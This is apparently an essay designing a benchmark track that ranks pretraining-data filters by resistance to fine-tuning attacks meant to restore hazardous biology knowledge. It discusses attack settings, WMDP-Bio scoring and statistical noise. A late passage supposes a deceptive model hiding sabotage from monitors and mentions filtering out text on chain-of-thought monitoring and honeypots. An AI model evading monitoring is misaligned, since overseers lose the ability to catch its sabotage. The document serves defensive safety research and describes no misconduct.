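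A search also adds noise to the ranking. Optuna may find good settings early for one model and never find them for an equally resistant one. Even if all settings were equally effective, measurement errors would make some trials look better, and the organizers would pick the luckiest. With independent, normally distributed errors, the best of 40 such trials would overstate the attack's strength by about 2.2 standard deviations on average, compared with 1.0 for the best of four. To reduce this bias, the organizers should use the same number of trials for every model, then repeat the winning settings with a new random seed and count only the repeat.

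### When entrants know the attack

Hossain and colleagues illustrated how developers can prepare for an attack. They weakened their LoRA attack by limiting it to 64 steps and making only 2% of its data harmful. For each of three models, they found the strongest version of this attack and tuned two defences against it. They then searched again for the strongest attack on each tuned model.

Under the weakened attack, Booster, one of the tuned defences, lowered the harmfulness score of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07, but that of Llama 3 8B only from 0.56 to 0.41. Against the full-strength LoRA attack, every defended model scored at least 0.82. A track that announced the weakened attack as its only test would have rewarded Booster for protection that a stronger attacker could remove.

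Entrants in a corpus track can't tune a post-training defence, but they could do something similar by choosing among corpora. The fixed recipe is public, so they could train small models on dozens of filtered corpora, run the attack on each model, and submit the corpus that did best. Even if they didn't intend to cheat, part of that corpus's advantage might come from a chance fit to the attack's settings rather than from real differences in filtering.

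### A published grid and a hidden attack

The organizers could keep most of the benefits of a fixed attack by publishing a small grid of fine-tuning settings and running one or two more attacks after submissions close. The grid might try three learning rates with both full-parameter fine-tuning and LoRA, giving six runs. All would use the same token budget, and the organizers would judge each model by the most successful run that met the utility constraint. Entrants could repeat the six runs, and no submission would benefit much from one badly chosen learning rate.

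The extra attacks would keep entrants from preparing for exact settings. The organizers could announce the allowed methods, the range of learning rates and the maximum budget, much as a safe's TL-15 rating specifies tools and time. After the deadline, they would use a public random number to draw exact settings from those ranges, then run those attacks on every model. The draw would also prevent the organizers from choosing settings that favoured a particular entrant. It could produce a weak attack, so they should use the pilot results to exclude settings that rarely work.

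If a corpus ranked high on the grid but much lower under the hidden attacks, the organizers would have reason to suspect that its entrant had tuned it to the grid. They should repeat the attacks before concluding this, since a single run can be misleading. They would publish the hidden settings with the results so that others could check them, and draw new settings for the next round.

Eight runs would still explore far fewer settings than 40 trials. To find out what the grid misses, the organizers could run the full search on the baseline, the top-ranked submission and one submission chosen at random. With twenty submissions, the grid runs and these three searches would together take about 9,800 processor hours, roughly a third of the 28,600 needed to run the full search on every model. The organizers could adapt Hossain and colleagues' toolkit, which supports both predefined grids and searches.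 If the search found stronger attacks than the grid by a similar margin on all three models, the ranking would probably stay the same, although the published resistance figures would be too high. If the margins differed enough to change the order of the models, the organizers would need to search on the other submissions too before publishing a ranking.

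## Turning the attack's results into a score

After the attacks, the organizers have each model's accuracy on the target subject and on general tests before, during and after fine-tuning. To rank the corpora, they have to reduce these numbers to a score, and how they do so can change the ranking. They also need to know that a model can't do well on the target test without knowing the subject.

### Answering questions without reading them

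The full WMDP-Bio set has 1,273 questions. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest of the four answers gets 46% of them right, compared with 25% for random guessing. Their unfiltered model scored 52.79%, only about seven points higher than the longest-answer strategy.

To find questions with shortcuts, O'Brien and colleagues showed three larger models only the answer options. The models still chose correctly 50% to 55% of the time. The researchers removed the 405 questions that all three models got right and used the remaining 868, the "robust" set, for their main multiple-choice results. Some shortcuts probably remain, because a question stayed in if any one model got it wrong. The published figures imply that the three models would score about 27%, 29% and 34% on the robust set from the answer options alone.

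| Model | All 1,273 questions | 405 shortcut questions | 868 robust questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered baseline | 52.79% | 73.33% | 43.20% |
| Strong filter | 39.91% | 49.14% | 34.68% |
| Weak filter | 41.16% | 56.79% | 33.87% |

Elsewhere, O'Brien and colleagues report robust-set accuracies for the same models that differ from these by up to 0.7 points. In this comparison, the strong filter does better than the weak one on the full set but slightly worse on the robust set, where the difference is only about seven questions. A track that used every question would therefore rank these two corpora differently from one that left out the shortcut questions.

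Leaving out the shortcut questions makes the robust set harder to game, but it also hides some of the filter's effect. The strong filter lowered accuracy by 24 points on the shortcut questions, compared with 8.5 points on the robust set. A biology filter shouldn't have made so much difference if models answered the shortcut questions only by picking out long or oddly worded options. In some of these questions, probably only one option is a true statement about viruses, so a model that has learned the subject can choose it without seeing the question.

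### Hiding the options

In the cloze version, which hides the list of options, the tester counts the answer *a* with the highest value of

$$\frac{1}{|a|}\log P(a \mid q)$$

as the model's choice. Here *q* is the question and |*a*| is the length of the answer. Without the division, long answers would usually lose, because each extra word lowers the total probability. O'Brien and colleagues removed 197 questions that don't work in this form, such as those with "all of the above" among the options, which left 1,076. They had less need to remove the shortcut questions, since a model that can't compare the options can't use most of the shortcuts.

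The two formats can rank models differently. Gemma 3 4B scored nine points higher than O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model on the robust multiple-choice set, but both scored about 36% on the cloze set. Tulu 3 8B scored three points lower than Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on multiple choice but more than three points higher on cloze. A multiple-choice score therefore seems to depend partly on how well a model handles the format.

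Practice with the multiple-choice format didn't explain the gap between the filtered and unfiltered models, since training on exam questions added only about two points to each. But both models had already had plenty of practice, because their annealing data included 8.43 billion tokens of Flan, a collection of instruction-following tasks that includes multiple-choice questions. The proposed track's recipe might have no such stage, and some submitted corpora might contain few exam questions. A model trained on one of these could score low before the attack because it was bad at choosing among options, then improve during the attack as it learned the format. To check for this, the organizers could train a copy of each model on unrelated exam questions and see whether its score on the target subject rose.

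An attack on internal activations also suggested that multiple-choice scores can rise without new knowledge. Without changing the weights, O'Brien and colleagues searched for changes to the activations at five points in the network that made the model answer 32 practice questions correctly. The same changes worked surprisingly well on other multiple-choice questions, but not on the cloze set. They suspect that the attack taught the filtered models general tricks for multiple-choice tests, which is plausible because 32 questions contain very little virology. They offer a similar explanation for why false biology documents sometimes raised a model's scores.

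If the models are large enough to score above chance, cloze accuracy is the better main measure, with the robust set as a check. The scores below use accuracy, but for smaller models the organizers could adapt most of them to use the probability of the correct answer or the loss.

### Accuracy at the end of the attack

Studies of tamper resistance use different metrics and different attacks, so their results are hard to compare, as Hossain and colleagues complain. To put the main scoring options in the same notation, let *F*(*b*) be a filtered model's accuracy on the target subject after an attack of *b* tokens, and let *U*(*b*) be the unfiltered baseline's accuracy after the same attack. *F*(0) and *U*(0) are the accuracies before the attack, and *B* is the full budget.

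The simplest score is the accuracy at the end:

$$\text{end accuracy} = F(B)$$

A lower score is better, down to about 25% on a four-option test, which is what random guessing would get. The score describes the model an attacker would have after using the whole budget, and it doesn't require an attack on the baseline. It covers only one budget, but organizers who test the model several times during a run can publish *F*(*b*) for the budget used up to each test.

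End accuracy doesn't show how much of the result comes from the corpus. Suppose a filtered model ends at 52%. If the baseline ends at 53% after the same attack, the filter has lost nearly all its effect, but if the baseline ends at 70%, the filter still makes a large difference.

### Tokens needed to match the unfiltered baseline

Another option is to count the attack tokens that a filtered model needs to reach the baseline's original accuracy:

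$$N = \min\{\,b : F(b) \ge U(0)\,\}$$

Shilov and colleagues, Rathi and Radford, and Glarou and Jaggi all used versions of this score with loss in place of accuracy.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, applied it to models that learn from the amino-acid sequences of proteins instead of text. They removed viral proteins from the pretraining data of models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, then fine-tuned the models on the removed sequences. Because they tested the models only every 500 steps or more, they report how much fine-tuning recovery took as an interval, from the last test at which the filtered model was behind the baseline to the first at which it had caught up.

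On one group of viral proteins, the model with 650 million parameters caught up after 4.1 to 4.6 exaFLOPs (an exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations). The largest model, tested only four times, needed 14 to 24 exaFLOPs, or $47 to $79 of processor time. The two smallest models had already caught up at the first test, so their intervals have no useful lower end. Organizers who want to rank weak filters as well as strong ones therefore need some very early tests.

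The choice of unit can also affect a comparison. The largest model clearly took more compute to restore, but it uses 4.1 times as much compute per token as the 650-million-parameter model. Dividing its interval by 4.1 to compare tokens gives 3.4 to 5.9, which includes the smaller model's entire range. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that larger models need more tokens to recover, but this test doesn't show which of the two largest needed more.

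A single value of *N* can also hide differences within a subject. At 650 million parameters, performance on the viruses of greatest concern recovered after 1.2 to 1.7 exaFLOPs, less than half the compute needed for the group above. An organizer who published only the higher figure would overstate the filter's protection against the most worrying part of the subject.

Ranking methods by *N* can also reverse their order from before the attack, as it did for RMU and document filtering. Rathi and Radford found an even larger difference when the filter replaced individual medical tokens with a placeholder. Their largest RMU model needed only about one-thirteenth as many tokens as the filtered model to match the baseline.

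### The share of the gap that remains

Fine-tuning on virology papers usually improves the unfiltered baseline too. The tokens-to-baseline count ignores this improvement, because its target stays at *U*(0). The organizers can take it into account by attacking both models in the same way and calculating what share of the original gap is left:

$$R(b) = \frac{U(b)-F(b)}{U(0)-F(0)}$$

*R* is 1 when the gap is as large as it was before the attack, and 0 when the filtered model has caught up with a baseline that received the same training.

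An experiment by Maiwald and colleagues shows how much the choice of reference matters. They fine-tuned their largest models on laboratory measurements of how mutations affect non-viral proteins, then had the models rank mutations in viral proteins. The filtered model's average correlation with the laboratory rankings rose from 0.141 to 0.214, which closed 63% of the gap to the unfiltered model's original score. But the unfiltered model also improved and was still ahead by 0.091 after the same training. The original gap was about 0.116, so *R* is about 78%. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have undone most of the filter's effect when the baseline is the unfiltered model's original score, but it undid less than a quarter when the baseline is that model's score after the same training.

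*R* therefore separates the effect of the corpus from the improvement that fine-tuning would bring to any model. However, ranking by *R* has the drawback of favouring filters that opened a smaller gap to begin with. At a given scale, all submissions share the same baseline and therefore the same *U*(*b*), so ranking them by *U*(*b*) − *F*(*b*) gives the same order as ranking them by end accuracy. Only dividing by the original gap can change that order. For example, a filter that opens a gap of 2 points and keeps 1.8 of them has an *R* of 90%. One that opens a gap of 12 points and keeps 8 has an *R* of 67%, though it leaves the attacker with a much less knowledgeable model.

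A small original gap also makes the ratio unstable. O'Brien and colleagues' strong filter produced a gap of 11.9 points on the cloze set and 7.6 on the robust set. A one-point error in the remaining gap would change *R* by about 8 percentage points on the cloze set and 13 on the robust set. If the organizers publish *R*, they should give the original gap in points next to it and leave *R* blank when that gap is too small to measure reliably.

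### Safety multiplied by capability

The tamper resistance integral of Dahlgren and Muhamed combines the target subject and general ability in one number. At step *t* of an attack, safety *S*(*t*) is one minus the model's accuracy on WMDP-Bio. Capability *C*(*t*) is its average accuracy on MMLU, TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and ARC (science questions). The score is

$$\text{TRI} = \frac{1}{T}\int_0^T S(t)\,C(t)\,dt$$

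where *T* is the length of the attack, 500 steps in their experiments. Their own formula doesn't include the factor 1/*T*, but their published values are all below 1, which implies that they divided by *T*. The score is then the average of safety times capability over the attack. They estimated it from tests every 100 steps, with 100 questions from each benchmark.

Dahlgren and Muhamed multiply safety by capability because they want a model to have both at the same time, and the product penalizes an extreme failure on either one more than a simple average would. They take the product at each step of the attack before averaging, so that a model can't score well by being capable early and safe only later.

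Dahlgren and Muhamed tested eleven models, and the top two had no special defence against tampering. Phi-3-Mini came first with 0.358, followed by Qwen3 1.7B with 0.334. A version of Llama 3 8B Instruct that its developers had trained against perturbed activations came third with 0.321. Dahlgren and Muhamed say that it outperformed the undefended baseline, which scored 0.316. This is weak evidence for the defence, because the baseline was a later model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and the lead of 0.005 is smaller than the 0.022 difference they got from changing the batch size.

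The version of Llama 3 8B Instruct with the TAR defence came last. Dahlgren and Muhamed give its score as 0.145 in their ranking and 0.161 in the text without explaining the difference, but it would be last with either figure. Its average safety of 0.917 is more puzzling, because it means the model answered only about 8% of the WMDP-Bio questions correctly, far fewer than it would by guessing. The model probably failed to give a readable answer to most questions, and the formula counts this as extra safety. Organizers who use the formula could prevent this by capping safety at 0.75, the level expected from guessing.

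If every test had four options, random guessing would score 0.75 × 0.25, or about 0.19. That is higher than either figure for the TAR model and almost the same as the 0.194 of Llama 3.2 1B Instruct.

### Trading capability for hazardous knowledge

Multiplying safety by capability sets an exchange rate between them. Suppose a model's accuracy on the hazardous questions is at chance, 25%, so its safety is 0.75. If its capability is 0.45, the product is 0.3375. If training on another corpus raised capability to 0.50, the product would be the same with safety at 0.675, or 32.5% accuracy on the hazardous questions. Five points of general capability would therefore offset 7.5 points of hazardous accuracy.

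This is about as large as the effect of a real filter. O'Brien and colleagues' strong filter reduced accuracy by 7.6 points on the robust set and by 1.7 points on MMLU. With MMLU as the only measure of capability, the product before any attack is 0.279 for the filtered model and 0.256 for the unfiltered one. The two products would be equal if the unfiltered model's MMLU score were four points higher. An entrant in the mixing track could therefore get as much credit for adding good textbooks on history and law as for removing the dangerous biology.

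The exchange rate also changes from model to model. For small changes, one point of capability is worth *S*/*C* points of safety, so capability counts for more in models that have less of it. With safety at 0.75 and capability at 0.30, as in a small model, five more points of capability would offset an increase of almost 11 points in hazardous accuracy. Dahlgren and Muhamed suggest raising safety and capability to different powers. That would let the organizers adjust the exchange rate, but they would still need a reason to choose one, and it would still vary with the model.

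The integral also penalizes the defence for capability that the model loses during the attack. Dahlgren and Muhamed intend this, since they define a tamper-resistant model partly as one that stays capable during fine-tuning. But ordinary users can keep the original model, so only the attacker is left with the damaged copy. If the attack ruins the model before it learns any virology, the corpus has worked as a defence, but its score still falls. Only the model's capability before the attack matters to ordinary users. Capability after the attack is useful for deciding whether the attack counts, which is the purpose of the utility constraint.

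### An invented example with two corpora

The numbers in this example are invented. The organizers train one model on corpus A, which is strictly filtered, and one on corpus B, which is filtered more mildly and keeps more general science. They attack both models and the baseline with 300 million tokens. To keep the example simple, suppose the attack doesn't change general capability.

| Model | Target accuracy before the attack | After 100 million tokens | After 300 million tokens | General capability |
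|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered baseline | 50% | 58% | 60% | 45% |
| Corpus A | 26% | 50% | 52% | 42% |
| Corpus B | 38% | 47% | 55% | 45% |

The model trained on corpus A starts with much less knowledge than the other model, but relearns quickly and then levels off. The other model learns more slowly at first. The next table gives the four scores, calculated by drawing straight lines between the test results.

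| Score | Corpus A | Corpus B | Better corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| End accuracy | 52% | 55% | A |
| Tokens needed to match the baseline | 100 million | 175 million | B |
| Share of the gap remaining | 33% | 42% | B |
| Average of safety times capability | 0.224 | 0.233 | B |

Corpus B scores better than corpus A on three of the four scores. It does better on tokens because its model reaches 50% later, but this lead would disappear if the baseline had started at 51%, since both models would then have needed 200 million tokens. It does better on the share because its original gap was only half as large, 12 points against 24. In absolute terms, A's model ends further behind the baseline, by 8 points against 5 for B's.

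Corpus B scores higher on the product only because its model has greater general capability. A's model is safer over the whole attack, with an average safety of 0.533 against 0.518 for B's.

### Which scores to publish

The best measure depends on what the reader of the ranking wants to know. A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know how much an attacker could get out of it, which is *F*(*b*) at budgets an attacker could plausibly have. *N* is more useful for estimating how much text or processor time is needed to cancel the filter. However, matching the baseline doesn't make a model dangerous, since the unfiltered baseline in a small-scale track will have little knowledge. *R* is most useful to researchers who want to know whether a filter's effect lasts, apart from anything an unfiltered model would learn from the attack.

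For the ranking, the organizers could use *F*(*b*) at one budget announced in advance, and publish *N*, *R* and the values of *F*(*b*) at the other budgets in additional columns. This ranks the corpora by how many points of their effect survive, without rewarding a filter for a small original gap. The integral makes more sense for its original purpose of comparing finished models that differ widely in ability. In a track with a fixed recipe and a minimum capability score, the product adds less because the minimum already excludes useless models.

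General capability should have its own column, as it does in the results Maiwald and colleagues reported. In the 650-million-parameter model, restoring performance on viral proteins closed a gap of 0.36 to 0.44 in viral loss and raised the loss on non-viral proteins by 0.011 to 0.026. Readers can see that the attack did little damage to general capability, without anyone having to weigh the two losses against each other.

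Separate columns can still show that one corpus is better than another. When Rathi and Radford compared filters, they plotted each model's loss on medicine against its loss on biology, the knowledge they wanted to keep. For the same medical loss, filtering individual tokens gave a lower biology loss than filtering whole documents, so they could call token filtering better without setting an exchange rate between the two losses. In the invented example, neither corpus is better on both measures. Corpus A leaves the attacker with three points less accuracy on hazardous material, and corpus B gives ordinary users three points more general capability. The developer of a small research model could reasonably choose a different corpus from the developer of the most capable model available for download.

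## Whether the score can tell two corpora apart

Any score ranks the submissions, even when the differences between them are due to chance. The organizers therefore need to know how large a difference between two corpora must be for the track to detect it. On the evidence so far, training one model per corpus would probably be enough to distinguish a well-filtered corpus from an unfiltered one, but not to distinguish between two carefully filtered ones.

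### Sampling error on 868 questions

The WMDP-Bio questions are a sample of all those that specialists could have written, and a different sample would have given each model a slightly different accuracy. If a model gets a share *p* of *n* questions right, the standard error (the typical size of this chance variation) is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

On the robust set of 868 questions, O'Brien and colleagues report an accuracy of 34.68% with their strong filter and 33.87% with their weak one. The standard error is about 1.6 points for each model and 2.3 points for the gap between them. The gap is only 0.8 points, so the test doesn't establish which filter left less knowledge. The strong-filter model's true accuracy could plausibly be 5 points higher than the weak-filter model's or almost 4 points lower.

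The unfiltered baseline scored 43.20%, which is 8.5 points, or 3.7 standard errors, above the strong filter. Sampling error can't plausibly explain a gap that large. With this many questions, two filtered models would have to differ by about 4.5 points to pass the usual threshold of about two standard errors. A gap of 0.8 points would pass only if the test had about 26,000 questions.

These figures are slightly optimistic because the formula treats the questions as independent, and Deeb and Roger found that some WMDP questions rely on the same information.

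### Comparing answers question by question

Both models answered the same questions, and the organizers can use this to reduce the error. Questions that both models get right, or both get wrong, contribute nothing to the gap. If only the first model gets *b* of the questions right and only the second gets *c*, the gap is (*b* − *c*)/*n*, and its standard error is

$$SE_{\text{gap}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

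The two filtered models' scores differ by seven questions, so *b* − *c* is 7. O'Brien and colleagues don't report *b* and *c* separately, but they released the models, so anyone could count them. If the models' successes were unrelated, the models would disagree on about 390 questions, and the standard error would be 2.3 points, as before. The standard error shrinks as the models agree on more questions.

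*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on how much models pretrained on the same corpus might agree. It covers 50 pretraining runs on the same 300 billion tokens, ten at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Runs of the same size differed only in their random seed, which determined the initial weights and the order of the documents. The researchers measured agreement between seeds with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two models agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when their answers are identical. On two sets of school science questions, kappa was about 0.5 at the end of training.

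If the two filtered models agreed to the same degree about which questions they got right, they would disagree on about 195 of the 868 questions. The standard error of the gap would then fall to 1.6 points, the same reduction as doubling the number of questions would give. A lead of seven questions would still be only half a standard error. It would be convincing only if the models disagreed on no more than about a dozen questions, which is very unlikely for two models trained separately.

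This method shows whether two trained models differ, but a difference between the models doesn't mean their corpora differ. The models in *PolyPythias* learned from the same text and still gave many different answers.

### Pretraining runs with different seeds

A model's overall accuracy varies less between seeds than its individual answers do, because gains on some questions offset losses on others. Van der Wal and colleagues found that accuracy was generally consistent between seeds at each model size, except in two of the ten runs at 410 million parameters, where the training loss spiked and performance dropped suddenly. In the proposed track, a run like that could make a corpus look protective when the training had gone wrong. The test of general capability would probably reveal a severe case, and the organizers could announce in advance that they would repeat any run with a loss spike.

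Ordinary variation between seeds is harder to deal with. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) trained three models of its largest size, a billion parameters, on each of 25 corpora. On most tasks, the standard deviation between runs was as high as 2 percentage points for some corpora. If WMDP-Bio scores varied that much, two equally good corpora with one run each would differ by more than 5.5 points about one time in twenty. The effect of O'Brien and colleagues' strong filter would stand out against this variation, but a difference of 2 or 3 points between filters would not.

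O'Brien and colleagues list one model for each filter setting, so their results give no estimate of this variation. Their compute contract for pretraining cost $476,000, which helps explain why few researchers repeat runs at this scale. Van der Wal and colleagues mention one project that trained ten models with 7 billion parameters each, but its intermediate checkpoints aren't public.

A method that takes less compute can at least identify the noisy benchmarks. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) trained 20 models with a billion parameters, varying the initial weights in ten and the order of the data in the other ten. The benchmarks that varied most between these runs also tended to vary most between the last checkpoints of a single run. On ARC Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, scores ranged over 1.7 points within the final 30 checkpoints. The organizers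 could therefore test each model's last few checkpoints to see which benchmarks are noisy. This wouldn't reveal an unlucky seed, because all of a model's checkpoints share the same seed.

### Attack seeds and attack methods

Fine-tuning also uses random seeds, which determine things like the order of the attack text. When Qi, Wei and colleagues retested post-training defences, whether some attacks succeeded depended on the seed. A filtered model has no such defence to break, so its results may vary less between seeds, but the published figures aren't detailed enough to check.

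O'Brien and colleagues plotted a single mean and standard deviation for each model's four attacks, so the standard deviation combines chance variation with the difference between full-parameter fine-tuning and LoRA. Suppose full-parameter attacks raise a model's accuracy to 44% and 45%, and LoRA attacks raise it to 38% and 39%. The four results have a standard deviation of 3.5 points, although repeats of the same method differ by only one point. The mean of 41.5% also understates the accuracy an attacker could reach by choosing full-parameter fine-tuning.

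The organizers should report the two methods separately and estimate chance variation from repeats of the same method. Two repeats per model give a poor estimate, but the organizers could combine the estimates from all submissions if the variation between repeats seems similar across models.

More attacks on the same model can't average out the luck of its pretraining run. Let σ*ₚ* be the standard deviation between pretraining runs and σ*ₐ* the standard deviation between repeated attacks on one model. If the organizers pretrain *s* models on a corpus and attack each one *a* times, the standard error of the corpus's average score on a fixed set of questions is

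$$SE_{\text{corpus}} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_p^2}{s} + \frac{\sigma_a^2}{s\,a}}$$

Suppose the standard deviation between pretraining runs, σ*ₚ*, is 2 points, the high figure from *DataDecide*, and the standard deviation between attacks, σ*ₐ*, is 1 point, which is a guess. Attacking a single model once gives a standard error of 2.2 points, and attacking it 16 times only lowers that to 2.0. Attacking four separately pretrained models once each gives 1.1 points. If scores vary more between pretraining runs than between attacks, the organizers should spend any spare money on more pretraining runs, even though each one costs far more than an attack.

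### From small models to large ones

Repeating runs is practical with small models, but the resulting ranking of corpora has to hold for larger ones. Magnusson and colleagues tested this for ordinary benchmarks. They ranked the 25 corpora by how well models with 150 million parameters performed, then compared each pair of corpora at a billion parameters. The small-model ranking was right for about 80% of the 300 pairs and wrong for about 60 of them. Eight methods that extrapolated from several model sizes did no better for the same compute.

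Success depended heavily on the benchmark. Heineman and colleagues used the *DataDecide* models to investigate why. For each benchmark, they divided the spread of scores between corpora by the scatter of scores among a model's last checkpoints. This signal-to-noise ratio accounted for about 63% of the variation in how often a benchmark's small-scale rankings held at a billion parameters. Neither the spread nor the scatter alone predicted this well. In a pilot, the track's organizers could calculate a similar ratio for scores after an attack, using repeated attacks to measure the noise.

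The fixed recipe may cause some of the wrong conclusions. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, compared the DCLM corpus with a version that had more of the repetitive text removed. A 125-million-parameter model did better when trained on the original at one learning rate, but better when trained on the altered version at a slightly higher rate. A benchmark that used a single learning rate would have ranked one corpus above the other without showing this reversal.

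Wang and colleagues argue that a corpus should be judged by the best model a developer could train on it. They ranked 23 corpora with small models, then with larger ones whose settings they had tuned separately for each corpus. When they trained the small models at standard learning rates, the correlation between the two rankings was below 0.75 (1 would mean the same order). At much lower rates, it rose above 0.92.

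Training at a very low learning rate would be risky here, because a model trained that way learns less from the same text and would probably know too little specialist biology for a filter to make a measurable difference. The organizers could instead train the leading submissions at two ordinary learning rates and check whether their ranking changes.

None of these studies ran fine-tuning attacks on its models, so their results don't show whether rankings after such attacks hold at larger scales. Glarou and Jaggi's experiments provide more relevant evidence, since active suppression beat filtering alone at all four of their model sizes. But that is one comparison between two very different defences, and the ranking of two similar filters could easily reverse as model size changes.

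The *DataDecide* models would allow a first test without new pretraining, because they are public and some of their corpora differ by subject. A researcher could treat Dolma 1.7 as the unfiltered baseline and the version without code as the filtered corpus, then fine-tune models of several sizes from each on code. The three full runs at a billion parameters would give a rough estimate of how much results after an attack vary between pretraining seeds. Versions without Reddit posts, or without both mathematics and code, would provide a few more comparisons.

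### When every model is near chance

A small model may get specialist questions wrong no matter what its corpus contained. This is called a floor effect, because accuracy on a four-option multiple-choice test can't fall much below 25% however little a model knows. The 410-million-parameter models in *PolyPythias* did no better than chance on several difficult benchmarks, including ARC Challenge, after training on 300 billion tokens. The smallest model in *DataComp-LM* is about the same size and would train on only 8.2 billion.

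Suppose an unfiltered baseline scores 27% on the target subject and a perfect filter lowers this to 25%. With 868 questions, the standard error of the gap is about 2.1 points if the models' answers are independent, so the test would probably miss even a perfect filter. A fine-tuning attack might not help, because if the models are too small to learn specialist facts from papers, they will all stay near chance and every corpus will look resistant.

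O'Brien and colleagues designed their annealing data partly to avoid a weak baseline. They included a larger share of scientific text than the mixture they had modelled it on, and trained until the unfiltered model passed 50% on the full WMDP-Bio set. They stopped there because of cost and logistics.

Besides choosing an easier stand-in subject, the organizers can score the probability a model gives to the correct answer instead of its accuracy, as Glarou and Jaggi did. Magnusson and colleagues found that the accuracy of small models on two programming benchmarks was almost useless for predicting which corpus would do better at a billion parameters. The average probability the small models gave to the correct answer predicted the better corpus in about 80% of pairs of corpora. Switching from accuracy to probability didn't help on two mathematics benchmarks.

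This measure has a weakness that matters more after an attack. In *DataDecide*, the total probability of all the answers, right and wrong, often predicted the better corpus as well as the correct answer's probability did. *DataDecide* suggests that this total may reflect general exposure to the subject. Fine-tuning on virology papers would probably make all virological phrases more likely, including those in wrong answers, so the correct answer's probability could rise without the model learning which answer was correct. The organizers could compare the correct answer's probability with those of the wrong ones, but in *DataDecide* such measures behaved much like accuracy and lost most of the advantage at small scale.

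Loss on held-out papers has a similar weakness, but it has very little sampling error because it averages over every token in the test text. That makes it a good way to screen small models, as long as the organizers confirm the result by testing larger models with questions.

Heineman and colleagues also got more reliable rankings by averaging results from several checkpoints and by dropping the noisier parts of a benchmark. Dropping parts could distort a safety test. WMDP-Bio, for example, covers six topics, and if the organizers dropped one because its results were noisy, entrants could leave material on that topic in their corpora without losing points.

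### Finalists and score bands

The organizers could screen all submissions with small models, then train large models only on the best few. At the largest *DataComp-LM* scale, training five finalists and the unfiltered baseline three times each would take about 131,000 processor hours, slightly less than training all twenty submissions once. This screening could eliminate the best corpus. Wang and colleagues found that using small models trained at standard learning rates to choose only a few corpora could lead to a clearly worse large model. The organizers should therefore admit more finalists when the scores are close.

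Even then, some finalists will probably be too close to rank. The filters of O'Brien and colleagues are a useful example because the team also trained models on two combinations not yet discussed. In the table, "both stages" means the blocklist followed by the classifier, and all scores were measured before any attack.

| Pretraining filter | Annealing filter | WMDP-Bio, multiple choice | WMDP-Bio, cloze |
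|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 42.97% | 36.34% |
| Blocklist only | Blocklist only (the strong filter) | 35.37% | 24.44% |
| Blocklist only | Both stages (the weak filter) | 33.99% | 26.77% |
| Both stages | Both stages | 35.25% | 25.74% |
| Both stages | Blocklist only | 36.75% | 25.19% |

The weak filter ranks first of the four on multiple choice and last on cloze. On either test, the best and worst filtered models are about 1.2 standard errors apart, counting sampling error alone. All four are clearly better than no filter. Ranking the four would therefore be misleading. A score band would show them as tied, with the unfiltered corpus below them.

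The organizers could form the bands by putting every submission they can't distinguish from the best one in the top band, then starting the next band with the best of the rest. The margin for telling two submissions apart should include variation between pretraining runs and between attacks, as well as sampling error. It should also allow for the number of comparisons. Twenty submissions make 190 pairs, and a threshold of two standard errors would separate about nine of those pairs even if all the corpora were equally good.

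Bands can separate corpora that the track can't distinguish. Suppose three corpora leave the attacker with accuracies of 30%, 34% and 38%, and the margin of error is 5 points. The first two share the top band and the third falls into the next, although the second and third are effectively tied. The organizers should publish each corpus's score and margin of error next to its band so that developers can see such ties.

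## Adversarial fine-tuning as a test of dispositions

Entrants in the mixing track could submit corpora meant to make a model honest, polite or unwilling to help with crimes. The organizers would then have to test a disposition (a tendency to behave in a certain way) instead of knowledge. They would do this by fine-tuning the model on examples of the opposite behaviour, such as harmful requests paired with helpful answers. This attack may change every model so quickly that it shows little about the corpora. Filtering also works fairly well against dangerous knowledge, but some evidence suggests that it does little for dispositions.

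### Behaviours that need both

Flattering users is a disposition, and a model can do it without knowing any particular fact. Naming the protein a virus uses to enter a cell takes knowledge, and a model that hasn't learned the answer can only guess. A rough way to tell whether a failure comes from missing knowledge or from a disposition is to put the relevant information in the prompt. If the model can then do the task, it lacked knowledge, but if it still declines, the obstacle is probably a disposition.

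Toxicity is a borderline case, because writing an insult takes some vocabulary but no precise facts. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) found that filtering out toxic text made a model less likely to write such text and worse at recognizing it. Filtering for quality made the model worse at recognizing toxic text but more likely to write it. Filtering can therefore change the skill and the tendency in the same direction or in opposite directions.

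Compliance with harmful requests has two parts, disposition and knowledge. A model that agrees to explain how to pick a lock, then describes the method wrongly, has the disposition but not the knowledge. A single score for both can't show which of them a corpus changed.

Any model that can write a sentence can lie, but hiding sabotage from a monitoring system requires some knowledge of how the system works. Rathi and Radford mention the possibility of filtering out text about chain-of-thought monitoring (checking a model's written reasoning) and honeypots (staged chances to misbehave). This would remove knowledge that a deceptive model could use, without necessarily making the model more honest.

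### Why filtering might prevent knowledge but not dispositions

O'Brien and colleagues had a conflict to explain. Their biology filter had worked, but two other teams had found that filtering out toxic or harmful text could make a model less safe. Those teams suggested that a model sometimes has to see harmful behaviour to learn to avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues speculated that this is true only of "propensities", their word for dispositions. With the steps filled in, their argument is roughly this:

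1. Precise knowledge comes from a small share of the training documents, so a filter can remove most of its sources.
2. A disposition such as toxicity or compliance needs no precise knowledge, so a model can display it without those documents.
3. Some exposure to harmful behaviour helps a model learn to avoid it.
4. Filtering can therefore durably prevent knowledge, but not dispositions.

The small share of documents can't be the whole explanation. Casper and colleagues found that filtering out an entire scientific domain gave more lasting protection than filtering out a niche topic, even though a niche topic has fewer sources.

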